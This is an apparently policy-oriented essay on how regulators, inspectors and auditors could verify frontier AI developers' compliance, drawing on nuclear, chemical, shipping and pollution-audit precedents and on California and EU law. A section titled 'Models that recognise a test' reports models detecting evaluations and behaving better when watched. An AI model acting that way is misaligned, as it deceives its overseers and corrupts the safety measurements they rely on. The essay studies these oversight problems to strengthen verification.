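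Even the IAEA's methods can leave a low chance of detection at a single site. In *Multi-stratum Detection Probability Calculations for IAEA Safeguards*, Bevill, Krieger and colleagues (2021) analyzed a hypothetical enrichment plant using figures they considered representative of real calculations. Inspectors measure 137 of the plant's 1,800 cylinders. The cheater's best plan is to take almost all the material from one cylinder of enriched uranium and the rest from depleted stock. Inspectors would detect this only 11.2 percent of the time, because the plan exploits weaknesses in two separate samples.

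### Sampling inside a developer

Sampling does not work for choosing which frontier developers to inspect. If a regulator supervises ten developers and one is breaking the rules, the formula gives a sample of 10 × (1 − 0.05), or 9.5, so the regulator has to inspect all ten to be 95 percent sure of catching the violator. It can reduce its work only by checking fewer items inside each firm.

| List | A bad item | What inspectors do with each item they draw |
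|---|---|---|
| Training-run records | A run larger than the developer declared | Compare the declared computation with chip use and power records |
| Evaluation logs | A test result that the developer altered or invented | Repeat the test on the same version of the model |
| Chips | A chip that is missing or doing undeclared work | Locate the chip and examine its use |
| Incident files | A serious incident that the developer classed as minor | Read the original records and classify the incident again |

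Suppose a developer has 400 evaluation logs and has invented eight of them. Inspectors who pick logs at random need to repeat the tests in 125 of them to have a 95 percent chance of picking an invented log. That may be more than a small team can manage, because some tests of dangerous capabilities take specialists days. The team could instead check all 400 logs for simple inconsistencies, such as a test dated before the model existed, and repeat a few dozen tests in full.

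Regulators would also need an equivalent of the IAEA's goal amount, and a computing threshold could serve as one. Suppose a developer hides a training run of 10²⁶ operations by labelling parts of it as routine work for customers. If no part exceeds 10²⁴ operations, the run takes up at least 100 jobs. On a list of 5,000 jobs, inspectors would have to examine 148. If the parts could be ten times larger, the developer would need only ten jobs, and inspectors would have to examine 1,295. It would be less work to examine every large job, since there are few of them, and sample the small ones.

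This calculation fails if the developer understates the size of its jobs. As a precaution, the IAEA manual has inspectors check all of a facility's subtotals, since the arithmetic is quick, and use sampling only for individual items. An AI regulator could likewise add up the chip-hours of every declared job and compare the total with a cloud provider's bills. Ansari notes that cloud providers already collect these data for commercial reasons, but that each provider's records cover only its own machines.

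Some duties produce too few items to sample. If a law requires twelve named tests before a release and a developer skips one, a sample could miss it, so inspectors should check all twelve. The same goes for a developer's few largest training runs each year.

The developer has to hand over its complete list before it learns which items the inspectors have drawn. Otherwise it can correct those items or remove them from the list, and rewriting an electronic log takes much less time than refilling a uranium cylinder.

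### Why small numbers defeat a ranking

The same arithmetic limits what auditors can conclude about a state with few developers. Port inspectors have a similar problem with small ship registries. Under the formula in the Paris MoU's *Explanatory note* (2026), a registry qualifies for the white list if its detentions over three years are below a limit that rises with the number of inspections. The limit is about −0.01 at 49 inspections and 0.03 at 50, so a registry with no detentions needs at least 50 inspections before inspectors can call it significantly better than the 7 percent yardstick.

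The published lists are slightly more lenient. For 2023–2025, the Paris MoU put Poland (43 inspections) and Canada (35) on the white list. Neither had a detention, but both scored on the grey side of the line. This does not seem to be a favour to members, because the Paris MoU's *Annual Report 2024* treated Egypt, a non-member, the same way. Kuwait also had no detentions in 2023–2025, but its 26 inspections fell short of the 30 needed for a ranking, so its ships cannot qualify as low-risk.

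A state with two frontier developers would produce far fewer results. If auditors inspected each developer twice a year, they would complete 12 inspections in three years. Suppose the state supervises so badly that each inspection has a 20 percent chance of finding a serious breach. There would still be a 7 percent chance that all 12 inspections found none. With only one developer and six inspections, the chance would be 26 percent. A clean record would therefore be weak evidence of good supervision, and one bad result could make a competent regulator look incompetent.

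Auditors could collect more data by counting sampled records instead of inspections, but 300 test logs from one company reflect the same managers, software and habits. Auditors would learn a good deal about that company from them, but little about how the state would supervise another. In states with few inspections, it makes more sense to investigate each suspected breach and the regulator's response than to calculate a score.

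### How nuclear and chemical inspectors choose sites

The IAEA visits facilities more often if their material is easier to turn into a weapon, and adds random inspections at short notice. At many sites, it must return at roughly set intervals, but the operator does not know the day. In states that have accepted an additional protocol, which gives the IAEA wider access, inspectors can generally visit other locations with 24 hours' notice. If they are already at a nuclear site, they may need to give only two hours' notice to see another building there.

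In 2025 the IAEA carried out almost 3,000 verification activities in the field at more than 1,400 facilities and other locations, according to the Egyptian news site Sada El-Balad (2026). In 2024 the IAEA reported more than 3,000 activities at over 1,300 locations. That is about two per location each year, though the number varies widely between locations. Rafael Grossi, the agency's head, told the UN Security Council that inspectors had spent more than 14,000 days in the field in 2025, according to the Egyptian newspaper Shorouk (2026). This is an average of nearly five inspector-days per activity.

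The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which enforces the Chemical Weapons Convention, has a harder sampling problem because the chemical industry is large. In 2019, the last year before the pandemic, it carried out 241 industry inspections, while states had declared almost 5,000 sites open to inspection. Plants that handle the more dangerous chemicals get an initial inspection and then repeat visits based on risk. For the many plants that make ordinary organic chemicals, the convention requires a computer to select sites at random, with weights for geographical balance, the characteristics of the plant and proposals from member states.

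Weighting inspections by risk lets inspectors concentrate on risky sites without making the others safe places to cheat. Suppose an inspectorate can visit 20 of 100 sites, and ten sites are high-risk. It could give each high-risk site an 80 percent chance of a visit, which takes eight visits on average, and spread the other twelve across the remaining 90 sites, giving each about a 13 percent chance. If it instead visited the same 20 sites every year, including all ten high-risk ones, a violator could move to one of the other 80.

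Political limits on inspections also affect the odds of catching a violation. For the less sensitive plants, the convention caps the number of inspections in a country each year at three plus 5 percent of its plants, or at 20, whichever is lower. A country with 100 such plants can receive up to eight inspections, enough to cover 8 percent of them, while a country with 1,000 can receive only 20, enough to cover 2 percent. Each plant is thus less likely to be inspected in a state with a large chemical industry, and an AI agreement that limited inspections per country could favour the United States and China in the same way.

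The OPCW must give these ordinary plants at least five days' notice. A plant can hide documents in that time, but removing every trace of a chemical from its pipes may be harder. At some of the more sensitive plants, inspectors take samples to check for undeclared chemicals on the convention's lists. IAEA inspectors similarly wipe surfaces with cloths to look for microscopic particles of nuclear material. The IAEA found man-made uranium particles at three undeclared locations in Iran that it had inspected in 2019 and 2020, and accused Iran of trying to clean up the sites. Deleting a test log leaves no comparable residue, so inspectors of AI developers would depend more on short notice and on copies held by someone else.

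Random selection works only if inspectors can reach the items they select. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors from Iran after military attacks in June 2025. According to the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), the agency could draw no conclusion for 2025 about declared material it had been unable to verify, including 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. AI inspectors should likewise draw no conclusion about a record that is missing or inaccessible. If they drew another record at random instead, a developer could avoid detection by refusing access to the records it had falsified.

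### How much checking is enough to deter?

A regulator may not need a 95 percent chance of detection. The IAEA's stated objective includes deterring a violation through "the risk of early detection", and large fines such as the EU's can make a moderate risk sufficient. In the simplest model, a firm complies if

p × F > G

where p is the chance that the firm pays the penalty, F is the size of the penalty, and G is what the firm gains from the breach.

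Suppose falsifying ten of 1,000 safety records would save a developer €20 million, and the penalty is €200 million. The developer has a financial reason to comply once its chance of paying the penalty exceeds 10 percent. If detection always leads to payment, inspectors need to check only 11 records at random to exceed that threshold. They would need to check 259 for a 95 percent chance of detection.

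But detection does not always lead to payment. A regulator might lack the lawyers to prove its case, a minister might intervene, or a court might reduce the fine. If only a quarter of detected breaches end in full payment, the regulator needs a 40 percent chance of detection to keep p at 10 percent. That takes 50 checks, more than four times as many as if every detected breach led to full payment. If only one in twenty detected breaches led to payment, p could never exceed 5 percent, and even checking every record would not deter the firm.

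At the hypothetical enrichment plant, where the chance of detection is 11.2 percent, the penalty would have to be about nine times the gain to deter a violation. An AI regulator with a small staff could accept such odds for minor paperwork breaches if its fines were large. But it would be taking a serious risk with a breach that might help someone build a weapon, because a fine can't reverse that harm.

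The model also assumes that managers know the odds and respond to them sensibly. A developer that expects to overtake its rivals may consider the gain larger than any fine, and one close to bankruptcy may care little about a penalty it couldn't pay. Managers may also underestimate a risk they have not experienced. Regulators could help correct this by publishing how many inspections they carry out, but not how they choose them. Deterrence also can't prevent violations that a firm doesn't realise it is committing, for instance because its monitoring software fails to record incidents. Regulators have to find these failures to correct them, which is a reason to check more than the model requires.

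### Separate checks and shared evidence

A state with few inspectors can raise the chance of detection by combining several weak checks. Suppose one check detects a breach with probability 0.1 and two others with probability 0.4 each. If the checks are independent, all three miss it with probability 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.324, so at least one detects it with probability 0.676. Bevill and colleagues combine samples from different groups of nuclear material in the same way.

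This result depends on the checks being independent. Suppose all three rely on the developer's own logs, and a developer that breaks the rules successfully forges those logs half the time. If the logs are forged, every check fails. If they are genuine, the checks detect the breach with probabilities 0.2, 0.8 and 0.8, so each check's overall probability is still 0.1 or 0.4. With genuine logs, all three miss the breach only 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 3.2 percent of the time. But the logs are genuine in only half the cases, so the combined chance of detection is about 48 percent instead of 68. More checks of the same logs could never raise it above 50 percent.

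The same employees could have prepared a developer's published safety report, incident filing and questionnaire answers from one database, so these may not be three independent sources. Records from a cloud provider, a customer or a whistleblower are more likely to expose a forgery. Even these can depend on the developer's account, for example if the customer learned of an incident only from the developer.

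The IAEA compares what states report with what its inspectors find and with other sources such as news, research and commercial announcements. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) describes how the agency's database automatically gathers open sources twice a day for analysts to review. Krawec considers a similar public database for AI highly feasible, since researchers could build it without a developer's or government's consent. It would miss anything unpublished, but a country with few inspectors could use it to spot a contradiction, such as an announced model release with no matching training run in the developer's declaration.

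### Items missing from the list

The sampling formula applies only to items on the list. If a developer leaves an illegal training run off its list of 5,000 jobs, inspectors could check all 5,000 and still miss it, and the developer would pass the inspection.

Nuclear inspectors assess undeclared material separately from declared material. In 2025, the IAEA concluded that all nuclear material in 75 states with additional protocols remained in peaceful use, Sada El-Balad reported. For another 63 states with such protocols, it could draw this conclusion only about declared material, because it was still evaluating whether they had undeclared material or activities. That evaluation was unfinished for nearly half of these 138 states, despite inspectors' wide access and decades of experience.

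Syria shows how long an omission can remain unresolved. Bashar al-Assad's government was building a reactor that it had not declared, and no amount of sampling at Syria's declared sites would have revealed it. The IAEA made significant progress in resolving its questions only after nearly two decades of uncertainty, once a new government cooperated, according to The New Indian Express' *Nuclear power could more than triple by 2060, UN agency says*.

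AI regulators are in a weaker position. Ansari found that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom all rely on computing figures that developers report themselves, and that none has an independent technical way to check whether developers have disclosed every relevant training run. Krawec suggests that developers or data centre operators could submit itemised hardware lists, modelled on the IAEA's lists of nuclear material. She thinks this would be hard to achieve soon because it would need a central body with the power to demand the lists. The lists would help inspectors count chips at known sites, but a company could still leave a whole data centre off its list.

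A regulator can look for some omissions by sampling invoices from a cloud provider, rather than jobs from the developer's list, and checking whether each invoice corresponds to a declared job. An invoice without a matching job is evidence of an omission. This method works only if the sampled records come from outside the developer and cover the hidden activity. A secret data centre that the developer owns and pays for through another company would appear in neither the developer's list nor the cloud provider's invoices.

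## Can outside auditors stand in for a regulator without staff?

A regulator with too few staff to examine a developer's records can rely on a private auditor to do it. Flag states have long done something similar in shipping, delegating surveys to recognised organisations, most of which are classification societies such as Norway's DNV. The shipowner usually chooses the society and pays for the survey, which gives the society a reason to be lenient.

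### How ports expose careless surveyors

When port inspectors detain a ship, they judge whether a recognised organisation shares the blame, for example because its surveyor recently passed a badly corroded hull. The counts in Paris MoU's *Port State Control* (2026) add up to about 100 such cases among 688 detentions in 2025.

The Paris MoU grades recognised organisations on three years of inspections, using the same formula as for flags but with a benchmark of 2 percent instead of 7. In the 2022–2024 table in Paris MoU's *Port State Control*, DNV was held partly responsible for 36 detentions in 23,476 inspections, or 0.15 percent. Hellas Naval Bureau of Shipping was held partly responsible for 6 in 107, or 5.6 percent. That is about 37 times DNV's rate, but the limit for 107 inspections is about 5, so one fewer detention would have kept Hellas out of the lowest group. In 2023–2025, a combined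 category of other organisations had the worst record, with 35 detentions in 342 inspections.

DNV's good record may be partly due to its customers, since careful owners with newer ships may prefer a well-known classification society. Even so, a flag state with two officials and no surveyors can use these lists to stop delegating to the lowest-ranked organisations.

The lists exist because port inspectors, chosen by neither the owner nor the society, reinspect ships the society has already certified. Without these inspections, the flag state would see only certificates, which look the same whether the society was careful or careless. AI developers face no equivalent reinspection, so a regulator that relies on private auditors would have to arrange one itself.

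### Gujarat: auditors who reported what the client wanted

The Indian state of Gujarat has required outside audits of heavily polluting factories since 1996. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor, who measured its pollution in three seasons and sent a report to the state's pollution regulator. The scheme had safeguards on paper. Auditors needed technical qualifications and a new certificate every two years, could work for the same factory for at most three years in a row, and risked losing their certificate for a false report.

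Factories paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees to carry out. Many auditors were evidently skipping some of the measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested an alternative with the regulator's help. They took all 473 plants subject to these audits in two industrial regions and randomly assigned 233 to a new system. The other 240 kept the old one. The new system had four parts:

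1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. A central fund paid auditors a fixed 45,000 rupees per audit, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
3. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings, without warning the plant or the auditor.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat measurements. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

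The colleges also took repeat measurements at some of the other plants to see how auditors behaved under the old system. Auditors there had reported 7 percent of plants above the legal limit for particles in boiler smoke, but the colleges found 59 percent above it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, low enough to show compliance but not so low as to look suspicious. Across all pollutants, 29 percent of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance.

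The new system reduced false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80 percent. The plants under it then polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of the other plants (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). This estimate depends partly on a few very dirty plants under the old system. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the reduction shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14, though they had good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

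Almost all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. The regulator's penalties probably explain this. When the regulator acted on a reading over ten times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off utilities more than 70 percent of the time, but it did so less than 10 percent of the time for readings up to one and a half times the limit. Plants slightly over the limit therefore had little to fear from an honest report.

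Gujarat's auditors took over much of the measuring, but the regulator still did the punishing. It had disconnected the utilities of about a tenth of these plants in the year before the trial, so managers knew that a bad report could lead to punishment. If a regulator never acts on what auditors find, more honest reports are unlikely to change what firms do. About three in ten plants filed no audit in a given year, and the new system did not make filing more common.

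### Which part of the reform worked?

The trial cannot separate the effects of the four parts, because every plant in the new system got all of them. It does show that the change didn't come only from hiring better auditors, because some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported higher pollution at the plants in the new one. Higher pay alone is also unlikely to have made auditors more honest, since extra income would have helped a firm do better work under both systems.

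There is some evidence for two of the parts. Reported pollution under the new system jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when accuracy began to affect pay. Auditors whose work the colleges had recently rechecked also became more accurate at plants under the old system, perhaps because they realised that someone might check that work too. Neither comparison was randomised, so both are weaker evidence than the main results.

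Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on each other. An auditor with a guaranteed fee who did not fear rechecks could keep the money and invent the readings. If plants could still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would bring in business, and rechecks would have to outweigh that incentive. Random assignment achieves little if the fee is too low to pay for the measurements. This reasoning is convincing, and suggests that a government that copies only the cheapest part should not expect an 80 percent reduction.

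The researchers tentatively estimated that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and produced benefits worth $7,300. They followed the plants for only two years, and the colleges might eventually have started colluding with the auditors.

### Would this work with a handful of AI developers?

Rechecking could work better for AI than for pollution. In Gujarat, the typical recheck came ten days after the audit, and a plant's emissions could change in that time. A stored version of an AI model stays the same, so a second team using the same test and settings should get a similar result.

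Paying auditors from a central fund also seems feasible, since a government could charge developers a fee based on their revenue. Random assignment is harder because it requires a pool of eligible auditors. In Gujarat, between 34 and 42 audit firms took part each year. If only three firms could audit a frontier developer, and one had designed the developer's safety tests while another advised its main competitor, only the third would be free of conflicts of interest, and there would be nothing to randomise. The government could still appoint the auditor itself, so that the developer could not dismiss an auditor for being strict. Duflo and colleagues suggest appointments of more than a year where auditors need time to learn a client's business, as they would at an AI developer.

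Performance pay works only for findings that a second team can measure. If an auditor reports that a model solved 14 of 40 hacking tasks, a second team can rerun the tasks and compare the results. But no measurement can show whether an auditor was right to judge a developer's plan for containing its models adequate, and two competent auditors might honestly disagree. Governments could therefore use the Gujarat method for test results and records, but would need another way to assess auditors' judgement, such as having a panel of experts review a few complete audits.

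### The audits that states are introducing

Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual audits from 2028. A developer may release several models between audits, so annual audits are better suited to checking the developer's procedures than to checking each model.

Under California's scheme, developers can choose whether to hire an outside auditor. The governor signed the scheme into law as SB 813 on 9 September 2026, and the office of Senator McNerney, who wrote the bill, says it takes effect on 1 January. The law's text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires the state's Government Operations Agency to write criteria by the start of 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations", which are auditors with proven expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems. If someone later sues a developer for harm, the court can consider an audit that met the state's standards, but the audit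 does not settle the case.

A developer may pay its own verifier at market rates, as long as the payment does not depend on the result. The agency must consider whether a verifier manages conflicts of interest and stays free of the client's control. It must also write procedures for suspending verifiers that cover false statements and poor record-keeping. On the same day, the governor signed AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive.

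Gujarat's old system had similar safeguards, and auditors still filed false reports. SB 813's ban on payment by result helps, but a developer that dislikes an audit can hire another auditor next time. The law also doesn't provide for anyone to repeat a sample of a verifier's tests. The agency could still try to add such a check, since it has until 2028 to write the criteria.

The public may not learn much from these audits either. Each verifier must report every year to the agency and the legislature on its methods and on changes in its governance and funding. The law does not require the report to include the verifier's findings about any developer.

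In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI also voluntarily pledged to host embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company. Someone who is there every day could notice a skipped test that a visiting auditor would miss. But a company can withdraw a voluntary pledge, and the evaluators would be of little use to other governments if they needed the company's permission to publish.

Government bodies such as the British AI Security Institute are a natural choice for repeating private auditors' tests because they have no client to please. But like those auditors, they depend on developers for access unless a law grants it.

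### Proposals to license private verifiers

Under some proposals, private verifiers would do more than audit for a regulator. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield has proposed "regulatory markets", in which developers would have to buy oversight from private regulators that the government licenses and holds to its safety standards.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a voluntary scheme in which government would authorise several private bodies to certify developers. The bodies would compete on cost, technical standards and methods of checking. A certified developer would get protection from lawsuits over its customers' misuse of its models. Ball is a fellow at Fathom, a nonprofit that turned the idea into model legislation and backed SB 813.

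Legislators have taken up parts of these ideas. The table draws on the law's text, Ball, and AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an essay that criticises the approach.

| Scheme | Government's role | Effect on developers | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Sets criteria and designates verifiers | Voluntary; a court may consider the audit | Signed September 2026 |
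| Connecticut pilot | Consumer-protection department may approve up to five verifiers | Certification helps in court but is not a full shield | Enacted spring 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act (US House) | Federal overseers receive the verifiers' reports | The largest developers must hire a licensed verifier | Introduced July 2026 |
| Ball's proposal | Authorises and oversees competing verifiers | Voluntary; protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse | Published 2025 |

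The governor signed SB 813, although AI Frontiers wrote that it had failed, and the signed law lacks the liability shield that the essay describes. Without the shield, the law is less attractive to developers, but a lenient verifier cannot take away a victim's right to sue.

### The case for private auditors

Supporters of outside auditors argue that private firms can pay salaries that a government pay scale does not allow, so they may be able to hire people who understand frontier models. Supporters also argue that these firms can revise a test in weeks, while a legislature may take years to change a rule. Ball thinks government regulators are unlikely to adapt quickly enough.

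The third argument is that sharing an audit costs less, which matters most to states with few staff. Suppose a thorough audit of one developer costs $5 million. If fifty market states each commissioned their own, they would spend $250 million and the developer would answer the same questions fifty times. If they shared one audit, each would pay $100,000, which most countries could afford, while few could afford $5 million.

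Ball adds that developers could learn from each other's safety work through a verifier. Antitrust law may prevent competitors from sharing this information directly, but a third party could collect it and pass on what is useful.

### The case against them

The main objection is that auditors depend on the firms they audit, and Gujarat is strong evidence for it. AI Frontiers argues that verifiers would have the same conflict of interest because developers would typically choose and pay them. Ball says his proposal includes safeguards against a race to the bottom, and government could withdraw a lax verifier's authorisation. But officials would first have to discover that the verifier is lax, which takes some of the expertise the scheme was supposed to make unnecessary.

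The shortage of clients makes the conflict worse. An accounting firm with thousands of clients loses little income if one leaves, but an auditor that specialises in frontier AI and has five equal clients would lose a fifth. Duflo and colleagues note that each auditor has more reason to protect its reputation in a market with few auditors, but add that recent American experience suggests this is not enough without government oversight.

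Auditors also see only what the developer lets them see. An auditor under an ordinary contract can complain about a missing log but cannot seize it. If the developer refuses to hand it over, the auditor can withhold approval, but under a voluntary scheme the developer may then go without approval. A home state can solve this by giving auditors a legal right of access to records and staff, though a market state usually cannot.

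Gujarat's auditors arranged their visits in advance under both systems, so a plant could run its filters for the day and turn them off afterwards. A developer could likewise put stronger safeguards on the version of a model it gives the auditor than on the one customers use. To catch this, auditors would have to compare the two versions at a time they chose themselves.

### Could insurers do better?

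AI Frontiers proposes compulsory liability insurance for developers instead of verifiers. A developer would still choose and pay its insurer, but an insurer that overlooked a serious danger might have to pay for the damage.

Suppose an insurer covers a developer's first $1 billion of liability and thinks there is a 1 percent chance each year of having to pay it all. Its expected loss is $10 million a year, so it has to charge more than that. If better safeguards halve the risk, the insurer can lower the premium by about $5 million. It therefore has a reason to send its own experts to check that the safeguards work, and the state does not have to pay them.

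This incentive weakens for the largest disasters. If an accident caused $50 billion of damage, the insurer would pay for only 2 percent of it. Insurers also have few past accidents from which to estimate the risk. They usually pay only when the developer is legally liable, which a victim in another country may struggle to prove.

Insurance is also a poor way to verify procedures. If a developer fails to report an incident that caused no losses, the insurer has no claim to pay and little reason to look for the breach. It might prefer that the incident stay secret, since publicity could lead to claims. Compulsory insurance could supplement audits by giving insurers a financial stake in whether safeguards work, but a state would still need another way to check that developers test their models and report incidents.

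### When can one state accept another's audit?

If Kenya wants to rely on a Californian verifier's audit instead of commissioning its own, it first needs to know that the audit covers Kenya's rules. SB 813 defines its audits as assessments of what a developer needs to comply with California's law. An audit could correctly find that a developer reported every incident covered by California's law, even if the developer had not disclosed others covered by Kenya's rules.

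Common standards would solve this. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025), a report funded by Google's philanthropic arm, describes deliberate overlap between countries' rules as a way to stop companies shopping for a convenient regulator. It also notes that firms are unsure which outside checkers to hire because there are so many standards. Full agreement may take years, but states could start with a common list of tests and a common form for incident records. SB 813 leaves room for this because the agency must, where practicable, accept audits prepared for substantially similar requirements.

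Kenya also needs evidence that the verifier is competent. Accreditation provides this if a separate body examines the verifier's staff and methods and can withdraw its approval. States would have to agree on minimum requirements for accreditation. Otherwise developers would choose verifiers accredited by the most lenient state, much as shipowners choose lenient registries. States would also have to tell each other promptly when they suspended a verifier.

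Kenya could not judge the verifier's work from a certificate or a short summary. Its officials would need the working papers, including the test logs, the settings, the exact version of the model and a list of what the developer refused to provide. These papers may contain trade secrets or instructions for dangerous tests. Officials could read the most sensitive ones in a secure room at the verifier's office, or rely on experts from a shared regional body.

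Finally, Kenya needs the right to have someone repeat part of the audit. If an audit has 60 test results, a 20 percent sample is 12 tests. Ten states could split these tests, each paying for one or two. If the verifier had misreported ten of the 60 results, the states would have about a 91 percent chance of repeating at least one of them. The developer would have to keep the tested version of the model and give the second team access to it. The developer could accept this as a condition of selling in those states, or the home state could require it by law.

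If the repeated tests contradicted the audit, Kenya would need to be free to reject the verifier's work, even if California still recognised it. EU countries did not have that freedom with new cars, because they had to accept each other's approvals, including those for Volkswagen's diesels.

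## Can a country check a developer based abroad whose model it uses?

A government that distrusts a foreign audit can examine the model, much as a port inspects a ship whose certificates it doubts. It can start without the developer's permission, because people in the country already use the model. But unlike a port inspector, who can walk into the engine room, a customer of an AI service can only send text to a data centre abroad and read the text that comes back.

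### What a market state can see on its own

| Question | Can the state find out alone? | What it would need from the developer |
|---|---|---|
| How does the model on sale respond? | Yes, through an ordinary account | Permission for the most dangerous tests |
| What has the developer published? | Yes | Nothing |
| Did it run the required tests before release? | No | Test logs and staff testimony |
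| How did it train the model? | No | Training and computing records |
| Which unreleased models does it run, and for what? | No | Access to internal systems |
| Is the model on sale the one it tested? | Rarely | A reference copy of the tested model |

Officials can put thousands of questions to a model and compare its performance with the developer's claims. Suppose a developer reports that its model solved 10 of 50 hacking tasks, but officials get it to solve 35. The developer may have tested carelessly or lied, or the officials may have used better tools. Either way, the officials have a specific reason to ask for the developer's test logs.

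The developer's safeguards limit what such tests can show. If the model refuses to explain how to grow a pathogen, officials learn that the safeguards stopped that request, but not whether the model could answer it without them. The developer may also close the officials' account if they keep asking about pathogens.

A state can obtain more documents by making them a condition of sale or of government contracts. Mätzler notes that the EU also expects foreign developers to appoint a representative there. This gives officials someone to send demands to. A small country could copy this rule at little expense.

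It is also hard to tell whether a developer sells the same model it tested. In April 2025, Meta submitted a customised version of Llama 4 Maverick to a popular public ranking that differed from the version it released to the public. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a statistical test that can detect such differences. They compared answers from 31 commercial services offering Llama models with answers from Meta's original weights, and found detectable differences in 11. Some of these services may have compressed the model to save money. The method needs a reference copy of the model, which Meta had published. For a closed model, a market state has no such copy unless the developer provides one.

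### Models that recognise a test

Volkswagen programmed its cars to pollute less when their software detected the official test. AI models can also behave differently under test, even if nobody programmed them to. Tests often contain clues that they are tests, such as an invented company or a password left in an oddly convenient place, and models are trained on a lot of text about AI testing.

*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) measures how well models can tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of ordinary use. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83, which means that, given one transcript of each kind, it would rate the test as more test-like 83 percent of the time. Guessing would score 0.5, and humans scored 0.92.

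Recognising a test matters only if it changes a model's behaviour, and some evidence suggests that it does. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) reports that the model remarked on being tested in about 13 percent of transcripts from automated tests. When researchers suppressed the internal activity linked to this recognition, the model misbehaved somewhat more often. In February 2026, Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, declined to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because the model's output mentioned testing so often. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also found that models were distinguishing tests from real use more often than before.

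Suppose a model misbehaves in 2 percent of ordinary tasks, but recognises 80 percent of tests and behaves perfectly in those. Testers will measure a rate of 0.4 percent, a fifth of the true figure. Running ten times as many tests of the same kind would make their estimate more precise but would not correct the underestimate.

A model may behave differently when it detects a test, as Volkswagen's diesel cars did in emissions tests. A country that uses a foreign developer's model could reduce this problem by testing the model with real work. If its tax office already uses the model, officials could replay old requests with the personal details removed and check how the model handles them. This works less well for dangerous capabilities, because few genuine requests to a tax office involve pathogens or hacking. For those, testers need to examine the model's internals, and only the developer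 can give them that access if the model is closed.

### What the EU can demand, step by step

The EU is the only market state with detailed legal powers to get past these limits. It can escalate in five steps.

1. **Dialogue.** The AI Office talks to developers about how they assess and reduce risks. The European Commission calls these talks its first tool of choice and reserves its formal powers for cases where they are not enough.
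2. **Information.** Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the Commission can require documents and other information. According to Mondaq, each request must state its legal basis and purpose, set a deadline and warn of possible fines.
3. **Evaluation.** If that information is insufficient, or if officials want to investigate a large-scale risk, the AI Office can test the model itself after consulting the board of member states. The European Commission's *Article 92* allows it to appoint independent experts and request access, including to source code.
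4. **Measures.** The Commission can ask a developer to comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, an order to reduce a risk requires an evaluation that raised "serious and substantiated concern". If the developer offers commitments instead, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter.
5. **Fines.** The European Commission's *Article 101* covers breaches of the Act and also refusals to provide information or access. The Commission must first send its preliminary findings and hear the developer, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

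The detailed rules for evaluations took effect on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), officials can ask for the same access to the model's weights, source code and hosting infrastructure as the developer's own employees have, which is much more than an ordinary account gives. They can also make the developer switch off logging of their activity. This prevents the developer from learning the test questions and preparing the model for them next time, though the model could still recognise a test by itself.

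The independent experts must meet stricter conditions than California's private auditors. The Commission chooses them, and it has to consider any contracts they have had with a developer over at least the previous 12 months and any owners or staff they share with one. The developer can object to the Commission's choice but can't veto it.

If there is an urgent risk of serious damage, the Commission can also keep a model off the market before it has proved a breach, on the basis of an apparent infringement. In ordinary cases, the developer has at least 21 days to answer the preliminary findings. The Commission has five years from a breach to impose a fine. Each formal step restarts that period, up to a limit of ten years, not counting time in court.

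The penalty for refusing access needs to be as high as the penalty for the breach that the refusal might hide. Otherwise, a developer hiding a serious breach might find it cheaper to refuse the inspectors. Article 101 of the EU AI Act sets the same maximum for both, 3 percent of turnover, although *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) gives a maximum of 1 percent for refusing information or access.

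These powers do not let officials enter a developer's premises, so the Commission depends on the company to provide the right model and complete records. If a Californian developer refuses, the Commission can fine it or restrict its sales, but it cannot collect the files itself.

### What the EU has asked so far

The first requests went out in late August 2026, in two groups. Mondaq reports that one group covered security, external testing and the monitoring of models on sale, and went to companies including developers of some of the most advanced models. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data or joined the informal talks. Mondaq's date of 29 August must be wrong, because *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported the requests on 26 August. Mätzler's date of 24 August is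 consistent with that report. The recipients were in the United States, Europe and Asia, and included Chinese companies, according to Arab48, an Arabic-language news site.

Mätzler says each letter was titled "Simple request for information". According to Mondaq, companies need not answer a simple request about AI systems, but they can be fined for a misleading reply. The rule for general-purpose models appears stricter, because Article 101 of the EU AI Act allows a fine for failing to comply with any request under Article 91. Stan also reads the Act as making refusal punishable on its own.

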